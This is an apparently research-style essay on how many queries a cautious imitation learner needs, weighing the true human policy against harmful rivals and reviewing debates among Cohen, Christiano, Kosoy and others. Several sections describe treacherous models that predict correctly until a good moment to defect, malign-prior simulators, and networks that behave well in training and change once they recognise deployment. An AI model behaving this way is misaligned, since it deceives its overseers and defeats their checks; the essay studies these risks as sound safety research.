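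The invented agency is a favourable case, since each client's tastes are independent of the others' and a dozen simple numbers describe them all. Nobody has shown that the rivals of a real person's policy would fail in such large groups. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano accepted that querying would follow a logarithmic pattern for a while, but objected that a worst-case theorem "doesn't help as much" if the real argument for practicality is a different one. Christiano wanted the missing step formalised. Cohen agreed, but thought this might be very hard to do without adding an assumption that the rivals behave as expected.

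## How far do demonstrations before deployment raise the weight?

Cohen and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for the fourth power. The imitator queries the human N times in a row before taking any action of its own, which amounts to watching the human work. Its posterior weights after those queries then become its prior weights. This works because Theorem 1 holds for any weights and any environment, including one that begins in the middle of a salesperson's career. The w in the bound is then the true policy's weight after N demonstrations. They expect, from an informal argument, that this weight "could usually be made quite large", unless most policies on the list behave almost identically for the first N steps.

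The demonstrations are themselves queries, so the remedy helps only if N is much smaller than the number of queries it saves. It may still suit the human. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Hoque and others, who noted that demonstrators often find consecutive questions more convenient than the same questions spread over a long time.

### What one demonstration adds

Let h be the human's actions during the N demonstrations, and let P(h) and M(h) again be the probabilities that the true policy and the Bayes mixture give to them. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, write the posterior weight as:

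weight after N demonstrations = w · P(h)/M(h)

A demonstration therefore raises the true policy's weight only if the mixture predicted it less well than the true policy did.

The mixture includes the true policy, so it helps to separate out the others. Let R(h) be the average probability that the false policies give to the same actions, weighted by their prior weights. Then:

odds on the true policy after N demonstrations = odds before · P(h)/R(h)

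When the human holds the price for the second client of the sales example, the true policy C had given that action a probability of 0.9, and the false policies A and B together had given it 0.4. The odds on C rise from 0.3/0.7 by a factor of 0.9/0.4, to 0.96, which is a weight of 0.49 as before. A demonstration raises C's weight more when the other policies predict the human's action badly. If every policy gave the action the same high probability, the weight doesn't change, so a thousand routine emails can raise it less than one unusual email.

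Demonstrations can also lower the weight, when the human happens to take an action that had a low probability under the true policy. Large losses are rare because the inverse of the true policy's weight never rises on average. The chance that the demonstrations leave the weight below a hundredth of its starting value is therefore at most 1 percent. There is no similar guarantee that the weight will rise.

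### Half the list at a time, or one policy at a time

Cohen and colleagues describe two extreme cases. In one, half the policies confidently predict one action and half confidently predict another, so the true policy's weight nearly doubles in a single step. In the other, policies of similar weight fail one at a time, as in the earlier worst cases. With 2^20 equally likely deterministic policies, the true policy's weight would be:

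| Demonstrations | Each refutes half the surviving policies | Each refutes one policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,048,566 |
| 20 | 1 | 1/1,048,556 |
| 524,288 | 1 | 1/524,288 |
| 1,048,575 | 1 | 1 |

So a weight that starts at 2^-L needs about L demonstrations to approach one in the first case and about 2^L in the second. In the second case, the human gains nothing by giving demonstrations before deployment, because a cautious imitator deployed immediately would have asked the same questions.

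The total number of demonstrations needed is proportional to L if each one refutes a constant share of the surviving weight, whether or not that share is a half. The true policy's weight doubles every 6.6 demonstrations if each refutes a tenth, and every 69 if each refutes a hundredth.

Even a total proportional to L can be large. Knowledge of a language is estimated at 12.5 million bits. At one bit per demonstration, a salesperson who writes 12,500 emails a year would need a thousand years to demonstrate a policy of that size. But Chernov and colleagues note that a step with many possible outcomes, such as an email, can provide more than one bit, although in the worst case only two of the outcomes ever occur. A 100-word email contains roughly 500 bits at one bit per character. If all of that unpredictability came from the imitator's ignorance of the policy, 25,000 emails would be enough,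 which is two years' work. A billion-bit policy would take 160 years. Real demonstrations would be slower, since some of an email's unpredictability comes from the human's own randomness, which provides no information about the policy.

### Why a high weight is not enough

Three of the four powers of 1/w in S, the limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities, come from the caution parameter α, so the designer must also raise α after the demonstrations to get the full benefit of a higher weight. After a thousand steps of the restaurant simulation run described earlier, the leading policy's weight had risen from 1/531,441 to about 0.8. If that was the true policy and the designer had reset α from 10^-14 to a hundredth of that policy's weight, S would have fallen from about 2 × 10^50 to 1.4 billion.

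In the best case, demonstrations raise the true policy's weight above 1 − α, so no rival is heavy enough to enter the top set. The query probability is then zero, the weights never change again, and the imitator copies the human exactly. If α is 0.01 and each demonstration refutes half the remaining rival weight, reaching that point takes about L + 7 demonstrations.

If a false policy's weight exceeds 1 − α, the imitator likewise copies that policy forever and never asks. In both cases the designer sees one policy with more than 99 percent of the weight and cannot tell the cases apart. Theorem 2 doesn't help, because its limit on the chance of losing the true policy is α/w. With a starting w of 2^-1000 and an α of 0.01, that limit is far greater than one. To raise α safely, the designer needs some reason to believe that the demonstrations favoured the true policy over any rival that has agreed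 with it so far.

### The dispute over the logarithmic phase

Paul Christiano and Michael Cohen argued about such rivals in 2021, in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Christiano accepted that one would first condition on some facts about the human, but expected the true policy's weight to remain low even then. Cohen replied that real observations are very informative. If an imitator first observed the paragraph Cohen was typing, at least half of the policies that started with more weight than the true one would have predicted something else. While observations keep contradicting rivals at this rate, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of 1/w. Cohen called this a "logarithmic regime" and was "not convinced" that it ever ends.

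Christiano answered that it must end if the list contains any *treacherous* models, which are rival models that contain a planner with its own goals. The planner predicts the human correctly so that the model keeps its weight, and gives a false prediction when that would serve its goals. Competent models of this kind would err less than once in any feasible period of training, so ordinary demonstrations would not refute them.

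Demonstrations cannot keep refuting a constant share of the weight forever. The true policy starts with a weight of 2^-L, so if each demonstration raises it by c bits, it reaches a weight of one after L/c demonstrations. This phase ends when either no substantial rivals remain or the remaining ones predict as well as the true policy. As an example of the second case, suppose the true policy and a thousand rivals that depart from it only late each have a weight of 2^-1000, and every demonstration halves the weight of all other policies.

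| Demonstrations | Weight of the true policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2^-1000 |
| 500 | 2^-500 |
| 990 | 1/2,025 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,002 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,001 |

Of a million demonstrations, the first thousand produce nearly all of the increase in the true policy's weight. The weight then levels off at a value that depends on how the true policy compares with the surviving rivals, and no longer on L.

Cohen argued that even the late rivals might be refuted in groups. Some moments offer much better opportunities for treachery than others, so many rivals should depart at the same moment, and one answer from the human would refute them all. Christiano objected that a competent model would avoid a moment when the imitator was almost certain to ask. If the imitator will ask only a billion times and there are a billion competent treacherous models, at least one of them should find an opportunity as good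 as the billionth best. Cohen responded that the imitator does not have to choose its billion moments in advance, because a departure itself triggers the query.

Cohen's response is correct about how the algorithm works, as long as the true policy is in the top set. A late departure then need not cause harm, but a billion departures at different times would still require a billion answers. Neither participant proved whether the departures would cluster, and any answer depends on guesses about how such programs would behave.

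The evidence for the early phase is better. In the restaurant simulation, each answer counted against many rivals at once. But every policy in that simulation has fixed probabilities, so none departs from the true policy only late in the run, and the simulation cannot show how the phase ends. For a list of all programs, the 2024 construction by Cohen and colleagues supports Christiano, because the true policy then has copies that depart only after some unprecedented event, and no earlier demonstration can refute them. However, a copy that needs 50 extra bits has too little weight to keep the true policy's weight low, and an α of 0.01 would exclude it. The rivals that could do so are those with shorter descriptions than the true policy.

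Given the weight at which the true policy stalls, Theorem 1 covers the later phase, for which Christiano wanted a theorem. In the example above, with two actions and a 1 percent chance of losing the true policy, S would be about 5 × 10^19, although an imitator that asked only when deterministic policies disagreed would need at most 1,000 more answers. There is still no theorem for how high the weight will be after N demonstrations.

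### Theorems about what happens after training

Demonstrations do come with such a guarantee in a world that restarts. This is the logarithmic result from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* mentioned earlier, and for a deterministic expert the reasoning resembles the count above. A policy that is wrong in more than 1 percent of episodes has a probability below 0.99^n of staying on the list after n independent episodes. If the list starts with 2^L policies, about 69L episodes, plus a few hundred, make it unlikely that any such policy remains.

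This works because the later episodes come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, so a policy that was rarely wrong in the demonstrations will rarely be wrong afterward. Without restarts, a rival policy can match the human's for N steps and differ at the next.

Chernov and colleagues proved a guarantee that needs no restarts, but it is for forecasting. Their learner predicts with a Bayes mixture over all programs and has already seen N steps. They replace the description length in Solomonoff's theorem with the *conditional description length*, the number of bits needed to specify the truth to someone who already has the data. The expected squared error from then on is at most:

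ln 2 · (conditional description length of the truth + description length of the number N) + a constant

Their example is a sequence that repeats one complicated picture. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels can take 6.3 million bits to describe, so Solomonoff's theorem allows millions of errors. Once the learner has seen the picture, "the same again" is a very short description of the rest of the sequence, and the new limit on further errors is a small constant.

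The term for N is necessary. Suppose a salesperson holds the price for exactly N clients and offers a discount to everyone afterwards. Someone who has just watched N clients can describe the policy fully as "switch now". But the mixture also had to reserve probability for a switch at every earlier client, and it assigns a switch at this point a probability of only about 2^-K, where K is the description length of N. For most numbers near a million, K is at least about 20 bits.

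A finer version of the theorem replaces the term for N with the description length of a number that measures how unusual the data are for the true policy. That description is short for typical data, so the limit need not grow as training gets longer. This version uses a stricter kind of conditional description, which must keep specifying the same policy as more data arrive and so cannot rely on the current value of N.

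Nobody seems to have proved anything similar for an imitator that asks. The designer can put the posterior weight into Theorem 1, as the remedy does, but a short conditional description does not guarantee a large posterior weight. Chernov and colleagues point out that the two need not agree, "not even within logarithmic accuracy", and they leave open what holds for lists other than the list of all programs. Cohen and colleagues still used the original prior weight when they restated their guarantees in 2024. Plaut and colleagues, whose learner asks a mentor for help, require the number of queries to grow more slowly than the length of the run, which is also a condition on the whole run.

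A direct translation of the forecasting result might not be much use anyway. Chernov and colleagues warn that when a bound is exponential in description length, a small term added to that length becomes a large factor in the bound. An extra log2 N bits would multiply 1/w by N and, with α lowered to match, S by N^4. After a million demonstrations, N^4 would be 10^24.

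## Is the cost set by the human policy's weight or by that of its harmful rivals?

Most of the false policies on an imitator's list would do little damage. One that offers a client an unnecessary discount is wrong about what the salesperson would do, but it wouldn't ruin the company. In the examples that force an imitator to ask about 1/w times, any error could be catastrophic. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that asks only when harmful policies could change the decision. Its limit on queries depends mainly on the ratio of the harmful policies' weight to the true policy's weight. The participants disagreed about whether that ratio is small.

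### Asking only when harmful policies could tip the decision

Kosoy's sketch covers deterministic policies and two actions, such as offering a discount and holding the price. The designer needs two numbers, whose letters had other meanings in earlier sections. Here δ is a lower bound on the prior weight of the true policy, and ε is an upper bound on the combined prior weight of all the harmful policies. The designer first discards every policy lighter than δ. At each step, the imitator adds up the prior weights of the surviving policies behind each action and follows two rules:

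- If one action leads by more than ε, or no surviving policy favours the other action, the imitator takes it.
- Otherwise it queries, and discards every policy that predicted the wrong answer.

Cohen explained that a lead of more than ε is enough because removing all the harmful policies would lower the leading total by at most ε, so the same action would still be ahead. The imitator therefore does what the harmless policies would have chosen by themselves.

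The number of queries has two parts. While the survivors' total weight is much greater than ε, the imitator queries only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. About log2(1/ε) answers bring the total down to roughly ε. After that, no lead can exceed ε, and the imitator queries whenever any two survivors disagree. But each survivor weighs at least δ, so only about ε/δ of them can be left, and each answer removes at least one. This gives:

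number of queries ≲ log2(1/ε) + ε/δ

Suppose the human's policy takes 30 bits, so δ is 2^-30, and the harmful policies together weigh at most 2^-20. The first part then takes about 20 answers and the second about 1,024. More exactly, each answer halves the excess over ε, so fewer than 2,048 survivors remain after 20 answers and the total cannot exceed 2,066. An imitator that acted only when all its policies agreed might need a billion answers. The next table keeps δ at 2^-30 and varies ε.

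| Weight of harmful policies, ε | log2(1/ε) | ε/δ | Approximate limit on queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-30 | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| 2^-20 | 20 | 1,024 | 1,044 |
| 2^-10 | 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,586 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 537 million | 537 million |

Christiano's lone-dissenter example fits the formula. All but one of its N policies are harmful, so ε is close to 1, δ is 1/N, and the limit is about N.

Where the query limit is lower, the guarantee is weaker. Take the earlier list of 1,000 equally likely sales policies, where each policy but one gives a discount to a different client. Suppose ten of those discounts would ruin the company, so ε is 0.01. For every client, holding the price has 0.998 more weight than giving the discount, so the imitator holds the price all 999 times without asking. If the human would have given client 50 a harmless discount, the imitator gets client 50 wrong. This error is acceptable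 under Kosoy's standard because the harmless policies would have made it too. Since the imitator never asks, it doesn't learn, and nothing ensures that it will come to match the human. Theorem 3 does ensure this for the cautious imitator.

### Four assumptions

Kosoy's argument for safety rests on four assumptions:

1. The true policy's prior weight is at least δ, and the designer knows δ.
2. The harmful policies' combined prior weight is at most ε, and the designer knows ε.
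3. A predictor is safe if it uses any part of the list that contains no harmful policies.
4. Replacing an action with a query never makes safe behaviour unsafe.

Kosoy acknowledged that finding δ and ε would not be easy, wanted a formal justification for the third assumption, and said people should question the fourth.

Taken literally, the second assumption does not help with a realistic human. "Give clients whatever they ask for" is a harmful policy with a short program, perhaps 50 bits long. If the human's policy takes a billion bits, this policy alone makes ε/δ at least 2^999,999,950. The formula becomes useful only after demonstrations have ruled out such policies, which is roughly when the logarithmic phase ends. If the human is deterministic, demonstrations rescale all the surviving weights by the same factor, so ε/δ changes only when policies are ruled out. From here on, ε/δ refers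 to the policies that have matched the human so far. The harmful rivals among them err only at rare moments.

The third assumption seemed plausible to Kosoy, but not beyond doubt. In an earlier comment in the same discussion, Kosoy had called a similar assumption "cheating", because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from some harmless policy. For example, suppose that three equally likely policies each grant a client two of three concessions, whatever the client has already received:

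| Policy | Discount | Late payment | Free cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Granting each concession leads refusing it by a third of the weight. If ε is smaller than that, the imitator grants all three without asking. None of the policies would grant all three, and the combination may bankrupt the company. The cautious imitator would ask about each concession as long as all three policies were in its top set.

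Kosoy suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy takes many bits to describe, even given the demonstrator's policy. That would not help here, because the dangerous strategy "grant everything" has a very short description.

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected to the fourth assumption because a self-driving car might ask its human for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. Cohen replied in the comments that the car could often foresee a possible query and alert the human a few seconds ahead. The human would then already be following the road when the query came, though some alerts would be false alarms. This may work for driving, but only when the car can foresee the query early enough. Christiano raised a related worry, that many systems might all stop to ask at the same moment.

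### Humans who act at random

Christiano agreed that the sketch "settles the query complexity question" when the human is deterministic. For humans who act at random, he expected the number of queries to grow with the square of the ratio, (ε/δ)², because a harmful model could then differ from the human by a small shift in probabilities. A ratio of 1,024 would mean about a million queries instead of a thousand.

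Christiano gave no derivation, but some increase is plausible because distinguishing two probabilities that differ by a small amount g takes on the order of 1/g² answers. Kosoy thought dropping the determinism assumption was mostly a technical matter, and Cohen replied with the warning described earlier about probabilities that tend to zero but have an infinite sum. Nobody in the discussion proved a bound on the number of queries for humans whose answers are random.

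The ratio may also determine how much computation the imitator needs. Christiano pointed out that ordinary training finds one good model and runs only that, whereas Kosoy's algorithm might have to run about ε/δ models. Demski made a similar estimate for neural networks. If one training run in ten produces a harmless model, a developer needs a group of about ten models, and if one in 10,000 does, about 10,000. Demski expected the real number to be much larger, because runs of the same training method tend to share the same faults. Cohen answered that most of the computation goes into finding the best model, and that the imitator would only have to keep the runners-up. But a deep learning run normally produces a single network, with no list of runners-up.

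### A few bits make a large difference

If the harmful rivals together weigh as much as a single program b bits shorter than the true policy, then ε/δ is 2^b, so a small difference in description length produces a large ratio. The table gives the time a human would need to answer 2^b questions at one per second.

| Advantage of the rivals, b | ε/δ | Time for ε/δ answers | Time for ε²/δ² answers |
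|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 20 bits | 1.0 million | 12 days | 35,000 years |
| 30 bits | 1.1 billion | 34 years | 37 billion years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^22 years | 5 × 10^52 years |

A salesperson who makes 500,000 decisions in a career could not give a million answers, so for an imitator of that salesperson, the formula is informative only if the rivals' advantage is less than about 19 bits.

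Christiano thought it quite possible that ε/δ is 2^100 or more. If the models are a trillion bits long, a 100-bit advantage is one ten-billionth of their length. He would be surprised if the shortest harmful model and the shortest intended one were that close in length, unless a model's skills were very cleanly separated from its values.

Cohen objected that one harmful model weighing n times as much as the true policy isn't the same as many harmful models, because a single answer still refutes it when it errs. Christiano replied that if a rival is 100 bits shorter than the true policy, there are probably about 2^100 rivals no longer than the true policy, because one can fill the spare bits in any way. Cohen accepted this but was unsure how many bits the filling itself would take.

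Programs that differ only in meaningless bits behave identically, so they all err at the same step and one answer from the human rules them all out. To force separate queries, the extra bits must change when the rival errs. About 31 bits would be enough to specify any one second in a 60-year working life. An advantage of 100 bits is therefore more than enough to allow for rivals that err one at a time, but it does not imply that such rivals exist.

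### Is the true policy shorter than its rivals?

Cohen's best guess was that the true policy has the advantage over its harmful rivals. A harmful rival has to predict what the human would do, to match them nearly all the time, and also determine when to deviate. The part that predicts the human's action would be a correct model by itself, and Cohen argued that it must be simpler than the whole rival.

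This argument holds for rivals built by adding an exception to the true policy. Suppose the instruction "except when" takes c bits and the description of the exception's moment takes k bits. The rival then has 2^-(c+k) times the true policy's weight. By Kraft's inequality, the factors 2^-k for all possible moments sum to at most one. All such rivals together therefore weigh at most 2^-c times as much as the true policy, so they contribute less than one to ε/δ. The ratio can be large only if some rivals reproduce nearly all of the human's behaviour with a program shorter than the true policy's.

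A rival policy can have a shorter description than the human's because it leaves something out. Suppose a salesperson follows a rule for product recalls that takes 200 bits to describe. A rival without the rule could have 2^200 times the weight of the true policy, match it until the first recall, and then do harm. But each answer about a recall counts against many of the rivals that lack the rule, so these rivals need not cause anywhere near 2^200 queries. For them, ε/δ greatly overstates the number of queries.

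Christiano meant a different kind of shortcut. A subroutine can be more complex than the program that contains it, because a short program can compute a longer one and then run it, as in the earlier example of AlphaZero. Similarly, a short program might find a compressed model of the human by reasoning, and then run it as a subroutine. Written out separately, that model could be much longer than the program that found it.

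The obvious answer is to remove only the part of the short program that makes it err and keep the rest of its reasoning, which would give a harmless model that is at least as short. Christiano anticipated this answer and considered it the real point in dispute. He observed that if it always worked, nobody would need Kosoy's algorithm or the cautious imitator, because the simplest model that fits the data would already be safe. Cohen replied that this was "my mainline opinion" and that the work on cautious imitation was for the case in which it is wrong.

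Demski thought researchers knew of no way to prove that harmful models must be longer. A model that predicts people already has to describe goals and planning, so a harmful one may be able to use those parts without adding length. Demski also suggested that a short piece of inserted code might turn any harmless model into a harmful one. By the calculation above, the insertion alone cannot give the harmful versions more prior weight than the original, but it could leave them with nearly as much, and then description length would offer little protection.

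Cohen replied that some methods might establish the difference, though not with certainty. Cohen also argued that any knowledge that helps a harmful model should be available to a harmless one, so only the relative weight of the two kinds matters. Kosoy too at first expected ε/δ to be small, but withdrew the argument for this after Christiano objected, and proposed a different prior.

### The case that imitation is safe anyway

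Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced program trained to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. An advanced imitator should imitate well, and one that took total control and accepted human extinction would be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell from a person.

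The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because no human has ever had the means to take control of humanity, and so history provides little evidence of what a person would do with them. The second half depends less on precedent, since most people plainly don't want everyone to die.

Cohen and Hutter then reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion, three of which concern whether a harmful model could be simpler or easier to find than a correct one.

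David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would". A learner might therefore pick the first rule wherever the human's actions fit both. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model has to account for all the data, and that a model that follows the human in most situations and the best possible plan in a few is longer than one that always follows the human. They add that no human has ever acted optimally in the extreme sense that would make the rule dangerous, so the data should count against it. This argument is convincing for the rule Krueger had in mind, but it doesn't rule out shorter harmful models that nobody has thought of.

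The second argument is Christiano's, from 2016, and it gives a concrete example of a shorter route. It concerns an idealised learner that weighs all programs by length. One program might describe a simple universe whose inhabitants produce copies of data from other worlds, including records of human behaviour on Earth. Its predictions would be correct until the inhabitants chose to depart from the record. Cohen and Hutter compare three explanations of the same data:

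| Explanation | What the program has to specify |
|---|---|
| Direct | How our world works, and where in it the data come from |
| Through a class of worlds | What makes a world important, which important world is ours, and where in it the data come from |
| Through simulated beings | Beings who copy data from important worlds, which of those worlds is ours, and where in it the data come from |

They claim that the second explanation is simpler than the third. If the beings pick worlds from some distribution, a program can use that distribution directly and leave the beings out. Including the beings doesn't save any bits on locating the data either, since they have to locate the same data.

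*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that if another universe has simpler laws than ours, running that universe and pointing to its beings' simulation of us might take fewer bits than describing us directly. According to *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, the indirect program needs the simple universe's laws and a pointer to the right simulation. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose for illustration that our universe's laws take 1,000 bits and the other's take 600. With a 300-bit pointer, the indirect program is 100 bits shorter than the direct one and has 2^100 times the weight. If the pointer takes 500 bits instead, the indirect program is 100 bits longer and has negligible weight by comparison.

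Christiano's point about subroutines also applies to the second explanation. If the beings arrive at their list of important worlds through long reasoning, the shortest description of the list may be a program that simulates the beings and their reasoning. Cohen and Hutter also reply that if the third explanation were the simplest, we should believe it about our own world. Christiano had already rejected a similar inference in the 2021 discussion. He argued that the shortest program that predicts well on a computer may take shortcuts about what matters for prediction, which gives us no reason to think reality works the same way.

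A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* expected the example to fail once somebody tried to formalise it. The commenter added that no machine in our universe can run the idealised learner, so the argument may not apply to the approximations people can build.

Cohen and Hutter adapt their third argument, which concerns neural networks, from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They consider a network in which one part computes what the human would do and another decides whether to pass the result on. If the second part always passes it on during training, they argue, a constant would do the same job. Training should then replace that part or put it to better use, because training adjusts the network towards accuracy and the second part adds none. They do not consider the argument conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built. It also concerns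 what training finds, which may differ from what a simplicity prior favours.

Even if Cohen and Hutter are right that imitation is probably safe, their argument doesn't supply a value for ε. A designer might be 95 percent confident that the harmful rivals weigh less than the true policy and still think it possible that they weigh 2^100 times as much. Setting ε for the first case would keep queries low, but in the second case the imitator could follow the harmful policies without asking. Setting ε for the second case would protect against them but raise the limit on queries far beyond what any human could answer.

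## Can a better prior or a more structured set of policies reduce the queries?

A designer can try to give the true policy more prior weight, or restrict the list of policies so that fewer rivals can cause queries. More weight alone cannot make Theorem 1 useful for a salesperson, who makes only about 500,000 decisions in a career. With two actions and a 1 percent chance of losing the true policy, S is at least 72 million even when w is 1. A better prior would help more under a tighter theorem. If queries grew in proportion to 1/w, as in the worst-case examples, the prior would have to encode the salesperson's policy in fewer than about 19 bits to keep queries below the number of decisions.

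No prior can reduce the queries for every human, because the weights sum to one. At most 2^19 policies, or about 500,000, can have a weight of 2^-19 or more. A designer who raises some weights has to lower others, so any gain depends on knowing something about the human in advance.

### Changing the language or limiting the computing time

If a new programming language describes the human's policy in c fewer bits, the policy's prior weight rises by a factor of 2^c, and S falls by a factor of about 2^(4c) once the designer has raised α to match. Saving ten bits divides S by about a trillion, but for a billion-bit policy, S has 1.2 billion digits and this removes only 12 of them. The saving cannot exceed the length of an interpreter between the two languages, so a language that shortens a billion-bit policy to 19 bits must already contain nearly a billion bits of relevant knowledge.

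A badly chosen language can greatly increase the error of MAP prediction. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, construct such a language from an ordinary one and a number N. In the new language, N ones followed by an old program run that program. N zeros describe a fair coin, and the other strings of N bits describe coins whose probability of heads exceeds 1/2 by 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The new language can express everything the old one could, using N extra bits. Yet if N is 30 and the coin is fair, MAP prediction has a total expected squared error of at least 12.8 million, compared with at most 21 for the Bayes mixture. When N is small, the new language has a short interpreter, so it passes the usual test of a natural language.

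A limit on computing time, such as the linear-time list of Cohen and colleagues, makes the imitator computable but could raise or lower w. If slow programs held 99 percent of the weight, removing them would multiply every other weight by 100, a gain of less than seven bits. But the limit may also remove the shortest program for the human's policy. If the shortest remaining program for that policy is 100 bits longer, w falls by a factor of 2^100.

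The limit might also remove harmful rivals that predict by simulating a whole universe. But linear time restricts only how the computation grows with the length of the history, so a rival may still do an enormous fixed amount of work at each step. Theorem 1 holds unchanged for the shorter list if we also assume that some fast program gives exactly the human's probabilities. No theorem covers how the limit changes the balance between the true policy and its rivals.

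### Kosoy's two-part prior

After withdrawing the argument that ε/δ should be small, Kosoy proposed a prior to counter one kind of rival, a program that simulates beings who copy data from our world. A program that predicts the human by simulating physics needs the laws of some universe and *bridge rules*, which specify where in that universe the data come from. Kosoy agreed with Christiano that the simulated beings could make the bridge rules much shorter, which would give the rival more weight than the true hypothesis.

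Kosoy's prior draws a policy in four steps:

1. Draw a program from the simplicity prior.
2. Draw a number of states from a distribution that often gives very large numbers.
3. Draw a random *finite automaton* with that many states. This is a machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves from state to state according to a fixed table.
4. Pass the program's output through the automaton.

In the new prior, a program supplies the physics, which may be slow to compute but has a short description, and an automaton supplies the bridge rules, which are fast to compute but may have a long description. Most of the automata are large. For example, if the probability of n states is proportional to n^-1.01, about 87 percent of them have more than a million states. Because every policy gets a large automaton whether it needs one or not, Kosoy expected a rival with short bridge rules to lose its advantage.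 The new prior differs from an ordinary simplicity prior only by a constant factor, but Kosoy observed that the original problem is also a constant factor.

One of Christiano's objections in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* was that bridge rules are only one of several known flaws in such priors, and a harmful rival could exploit any flaw that remains. Christiano found the approach "scary" for this reason, and preferred a learner that can match the insight of any reasoner inside its own hypotheses, so that it finds an improvement to the prior whenever that reasoner does. Kosoy replied that most flaws would not favour the rival. Beings who evolved in a universe that a flaw favours would tend to share the same bias, so they would target other universes that it favours. The flaw would therefore change ε and δ in similar ways.

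Christiano's other objection was that a short program could simulate a giant universe in which every possible computation runs. The bridge rules would then only have to select the output of one computation, and the large automaton would seem to provide this selection without adding to the description length.

Kosoy answered by estimating the probability that a random automaton with m states contains the particular automaton needed to select an n-bit program. Suppose the particular automaton has about n states. With two input symbols, 2n entries of the transition table have to be right, each with probability 1/m. There are about m^n ways to choose which states play which part, so the probability is about m^n · m^-2n, or m^-n. With n at 100 and m at a million, this is 10^-600, whereas a 100-bit program has a weight of about 10^-30. The probability is higher for smaller m, but Kosoy's formula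 never gives more than about 10^-235 for n = 100. Moving the complexity into the bridge rules therefore makes a rival much less likely.

The same calculation applies to the true policy. If linking the right physics to the salesperson's emails also requires a particular automaton, w contains the same tiny factor. The prior could therefore reduce ε/δ, as Kosoy intended, and still increase S. Kosoy hoped to prove that two agents who use this prior in the same universe, with roughly the same information, would reach similar posteriors, but the discussion contains no such proof.

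### Starting from a language model

A language model trained on human text could serve as background knowledge, so that the only bits left to specify are those that distinguish this salesperson from people in general. A designer could build each candidate policy from that model and b bits of adjustment, and give it a weight of 2^-b. Theorem 1 holds with w = 2^-b if some b-bit adjustment gives exactly the salesperson's probabilities.

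There seems to be no published measurement of b for an individual, although the 2026 work on excess description length offers a way to make one. What a small b would be worth is clearer for ordinary fine-tuning. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, consider a model that learns to answer questions from an expert's correct answers. If the expert's policy is one of 2^b candidates, and the model adopts the candidate that makes the answers in m demonstrations most probable, then with probability 1 − p its rate of wrong answers is at most:

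6 · ln(2 · 2^b / p) / m

For b = 1,000, about 419,000 demonstrations are enough for an error rate of 1 percent with 99 percent confidence. Doubling b to 2,000 roughly doubles that number, whereas in Theorem 1 the same change multiplies S by 2^4000.

Joshi and colleagues argue that even b measures more than a useful learner needs to know. A candidate policy must specify how likely the expert is to choose each wording, but a user with a mathematics question needs only one correct solution. So they replace the list of policies with a list of rules, each specifying the acceptable answers to every question. Infinitely many policies can satisfy one rule, so a short list can cover a vast set of experts. The number of demonstrations their learner needs is proportional to the logarithm of the number of rules.

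This takes a new learning method, because the usual one, picking any policy that makes the demonstrations most probable, can fail with only two rules. Suppose one rule allows only 0 as an answer to any question, the other allows either 0 or 1, and the expert always answers 0. Both rules fit every demonstration, so the usual method may pick a policy that answers 1 to every new question.

For a sales imitator, a list of rules would leave out the bits that concern only phrasing. But these guarantees require the questions to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and they allow a small share of wrong answers, so they do not apply in a world without restarts.

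Using a language model in place of a prior could also make the imitator less cautious. The imitator asks only when its candidates disagree, and candidates that all start from the same trained model may share its faults. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points. Evan Hubinger, who introduced the term "inner alignment", replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, and seem to differ less as they get larger.

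Kosoy then proposed training a network directly to decide when to ask, using many artificial environments drawn from a simplicity prior. Asking earns a reward of zero, and a forecast earns less the more it overstates the probability of any action. With a tolerance of 10 percent, a perfect forecast would earn about 0.1, while one that doubled an action's true probability would earn about −0.8. So the network should ask unless it is confident that it isn't overstating any action's probability, much as the cautious imitator's own probabilities stay at or below the human's.

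Hubinger objected that nothing ensures that the trained network pursues this reward. It might behave well in training and change its behaviour once it recognised the real world. Kosoy answered that it could not recognise the real world if that world were another draw from the same prior. Hubinger thought it impossible to keep any competitive system from recognising the real world, since almost any text from the internet would reveal the difference. They ultimately disagreed about realizability, which Kosoy's proposal and Theorem 1 both require.

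### Pooling the weight of similar policies

Christiano wanted "a tighter bound than just p(truth)", because the weight of the exact truth would probably stay very low. One candidate is the combined weight of all policies that behave like the human.

Programs that behave identically describe the same policy, so a designer can add their weights. This gains little when the programs differ only in meaningless padding. Adding k bits of padding to an L-bit program gives 2^k versions, each longer by k bits plus the ℓ(k) bits needed to specify k. Together, these versions weigh 2^-L × 2^-ℓ(k). By Kraft's inequality, 2^-ℓ(k) sums to at most one over all values of k, so the padded versions add at most 2^-L, which at most doubles the original program's weight.

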